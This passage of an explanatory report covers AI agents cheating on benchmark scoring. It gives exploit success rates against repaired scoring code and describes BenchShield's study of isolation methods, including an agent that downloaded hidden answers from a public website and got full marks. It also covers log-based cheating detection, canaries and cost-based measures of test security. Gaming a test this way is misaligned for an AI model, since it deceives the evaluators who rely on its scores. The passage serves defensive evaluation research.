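| Published exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| The scoring code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Honest attempts succeeded 93.1% of the time before the changes and 91.2% afterwards, so the changes did little harm to legitimate solutions. But the protection depends heavily on keeping the scoring code from the agent. The 2017 paper assumes an attacker who sees the defence before acting, so the last row is the relevant one by that standard. Repeated repair did help in that case. When Zeng and colleagues instead collected up to 15 successful attacks and made one repair with the same safeguards, attacks by an agent that knew the code succeeded 83.3% of the time.

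Separation cannot prevent all cheating. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined six standard ways of isolating an agent. A separate scoring environment removed most of the exposure, but none of the six helped when a scoring program awarded marks after an error or when its criteria did not fully capture the task. In one case, an agent downloaded the hidden answers from a public website, submitted them in the required format by the permitted route, and received full marks.

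A flawed test can still produce valid scores, because an agent may solve the task properly even when it could cheat. BenchShield therefore records what each agent did, using logs from the host computer that the agent cannot alter. It distinguished runs where the agent cheated from runs where cheating was only possible with 96% accuracy, compared with 36% for a detector that used only the agent's transcript. Evaluators with such records can discard the runs that involved cheating and keep the rest. Cheating occurred in 69% of the labelled runs, but this is not an estimate of how often agents cheat, because the collection includes runs where the agent was prompted to cheat.

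Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest using a canary, a random value hidden where an honest agent has no reason to look. If the value appears in an agent's work, the evaluator should not trust the score. A canary does not detect an agent that reads the hidden files without repeating the value.

One proposal is to measure a test's security by the cost of breaking it. For example, an evaluator could spend $10,000 on agents instructed to cheat, and treat the test as secure enough if they all fail. The evaluator would have to repeat this for each new generation of agents, because a stronger agent may succeed for much less money.
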